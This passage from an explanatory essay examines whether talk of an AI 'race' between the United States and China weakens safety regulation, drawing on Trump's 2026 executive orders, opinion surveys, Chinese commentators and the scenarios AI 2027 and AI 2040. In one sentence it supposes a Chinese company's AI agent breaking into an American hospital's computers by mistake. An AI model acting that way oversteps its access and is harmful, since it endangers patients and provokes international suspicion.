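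Abiri's evidence about the lead is weaker than it looks, because a percentage gap does not give the lead in months. A short lead can also count against rules, since it leaves less time to comply with them. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on whether rules slow innovation concerns environmental law. Unlike a limit on exhaust fumes, a limit on training runs is meant to slow engineers down. His case is better for light rules, such as safety tests before release, which take little of a developer's time.

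Arguments about an AI race have had mixed success against AI regulation. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, but his stated reason was that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws said the United States would lose the race to China without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it never became law.

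A clearer case came in May 2026, when President Trump postponed signing an order under which companies would voluntarily show the government their most powerful models before release. *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (Binkley, 2026) reports that he called off the ceremony hours beforehand. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (Reuters, 2026) relays a Semafor report that Musk, Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had pushed against the order.

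The president still signed an order within two weeks. The draft would have given the government between 14 and 90 days with each model, according to a New York Times report cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the final order asks for up to 30 days. Trump's stated reason, the delay and the shorter maximum are on record, but the claim that the race argument caused the change is an inference. Reuters mentions another possible cause, the industry's worry about its profits. In any case, the argument did not stop the order. Officials were alarmed by how well Anthropic's Mythos model found security flaws in software, and that alarm probably brought the order back.

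Trump has kept using the argument. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes his September rejection of a slowdown to his view of AI as a contest with China. In early October he also rejected calls to work with China on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He announced the joint guardrails with Xi about seven weeks later.

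### Does race talk change what voters want?

One survey experiment comes close to testing this. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter in a 2019 report by a research group then based at Oxford, describes how American adults responded to different messages about an arms race. All of them first read that analysts believed "an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. Some then read a short news article, chosen at random from three:

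- a National Security Council official wanted heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China;
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the good of all people.

Everyone then said how much they agreed with two statements: that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some of its advantages.

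The official's call to stay ahead made little difference. Musk's warning cut agreement with the military statement by 27 percent. Hawking's warning described the same danger but had no clear effect, so the Musk result may be partly due to who gave the warning, or to chance. On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

The experiment can't show the effect of the word "race", because every participant read it. A direct test would give half the participants the same facts about spending without the word, then ask everyone how fast they expected China to move and whether they supported safety tests. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and it surveyed only Americans, so it doesn't show how Chinese readers would react.

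Later polls suggest that many people want their country to lead in AI and also want rules for it. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of U.S. leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2026), only 22 percent said that leading the world was not too important or not at all important. Yet in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority of voters chose stricter rules even if they might mean losing the lead. Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026) describes a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists' groups with an interest in AI regulation.

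The preference for rules extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries in which people judged hypothetical policies with varying features. On average, they favoured safety over innovation and international rules over national ones.

If talk of a race weakens rules, it probably does so through officials and legislators, who hear from lobbyists more often than voters do. The polls can't rule out that support for rules would be even higher without such talk.

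### What a rival hears

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing worries mainly that race talk deepens mistrust. Each side becomes quicker to misread the other's precautions, and a politician who proposes cooperation seems to be giving up an advantage. AI makes such misreadings more dangerous because a fault can look like an attack. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital's computers by mistake, officials who thought of the two countries as racing would be quicker to suspect an order from Beijing.

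Xiao gives reasons but no measurements. Transformer reports a small piece of direct evidence from Samm Sacks, who was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at one meeting said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes how American talk of a race can weaken the Chinese side of a possible agreement.

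Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, considers what Beijing should do if it believes American companies' claims that whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else. It could try to catch up by any means, including theft, or try to stop AI development everywhere by disrupting the supply of chips from Taiwan. Claims meant to win funding in Washington could therefore raise the risk of war.

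China's actions fit this account only in part. Werner lists China's responses to American chip controls, including limits on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and a $47.5 billion chip fund in 2024. China would presumably have responded to the controls this way whatever Americans called the contest. Race talk may still have contributed indirectly, by helping to produce the controls. But the fund was the third of its kind, and the first two, in 2014 and 2019, came before the controls.

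Another difficulty for the self-fulfilling argument is that Americans have talked of an AI race with China since 2017, yet Beijing's plans still aim mainly at wide use of AI, even if its interest in AGI is growing. China has also kept its reviews of models before release, so race talk hasn't led both countries to drop their rules. Nor has it prevented small cooperative steps of the kind Xiao recommends, such as the incident channel.

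### Would there be a race without the word?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted from the start that race talk also reflects real changes, such as research groups competing for a limited pool of talent and countries like China announcing plans for global leadership. The Hoover Institution (2026) describes as fact two "barely controlled AI races", one between about five companies and the other between the superpowers. Werner herself thinks that capital, chips and access to research methods matter far more to China's chances of catching up than American rhetoric does.

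RAND's survey suggests that suspicion of China doesn't depend on AI either. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership in it was more important, but they were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concludes that this worry comes from broader views of China.

If everyone stopped calling AI development a race, companies would still lose customers to competitors with better models, and armies would still want what their rivals had. But lobbyists would lose an argument against safety tests that needs no evidence about the tests, and officials would find it easier to talk to Beijing without looking weak. This suggests that race talk does little to set the pace of research but has more influence over whether anyone manages to limit that pace.

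### Can a warning spread the idea?

Scenarios written to warn against a race also describe one vividly. Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He raised the same problem that OpenBrain's committee faces in the scenario, but he did not accept the case for slowing down.

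*AI 2027* probably didn't give Vance the idea. In February 2025, two months before it was published, he told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and warned about authoritarian regimes' use of AI, as Abiri recounts. The scenario can also have the opposite effect, since Abiri himself cites it to illustrate how racing closes off the chance of arms control.

Evidence about readers in China is thinner. One secondhand account suggests that many Chinese reports on the scenario left out DeepCent and the contest with the United States and concentrated on the technology. If so, their readers learned that superhuman AI might be close but heard less about a race to build it. That could make Chinese officials more cautious or more ambitious, and we can't tell which from the coverage alone.

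The AI Futures Project faced the same question when it wrote *AI 2040*. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticised drafts of Plan A, objected to its framing as a race with China because he expects other kinds of disruption. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's co-authors, answered that people now think and talk in these terms, especially in Washington, and that a plan has to acknowledge this. thezvi, who reports the exchange, says he has fought the race framing for years but sides with Larsen. He expects most readers would dismiss a scenario that ignored how little the two countries trust each other.

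Larsen's factual claim has support from people who dislike the framing. The Cairo Review says the idea of a winner-takes-all contest has "seized Washington", including most think tanks. Another critic, Poplicola, thinks Plan A underestimates American hostility to China and so gives the rivalry too little weight. But Larsen's answer concerns what will persuade readers today, while Ngo's objection is partly a prediction. If Ngo is right about other disruptions, a plan built around China would prepare its readers for the wrong crisis.

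What readers remember may matter more than how often the word "race" appears. The few sentences thezvi expects readers to remember from Plan A include a deal with China, and none is about beating it. *AI 2027* offered no such plan, so readers who found its slowdown ending implausible were left with its race ending.
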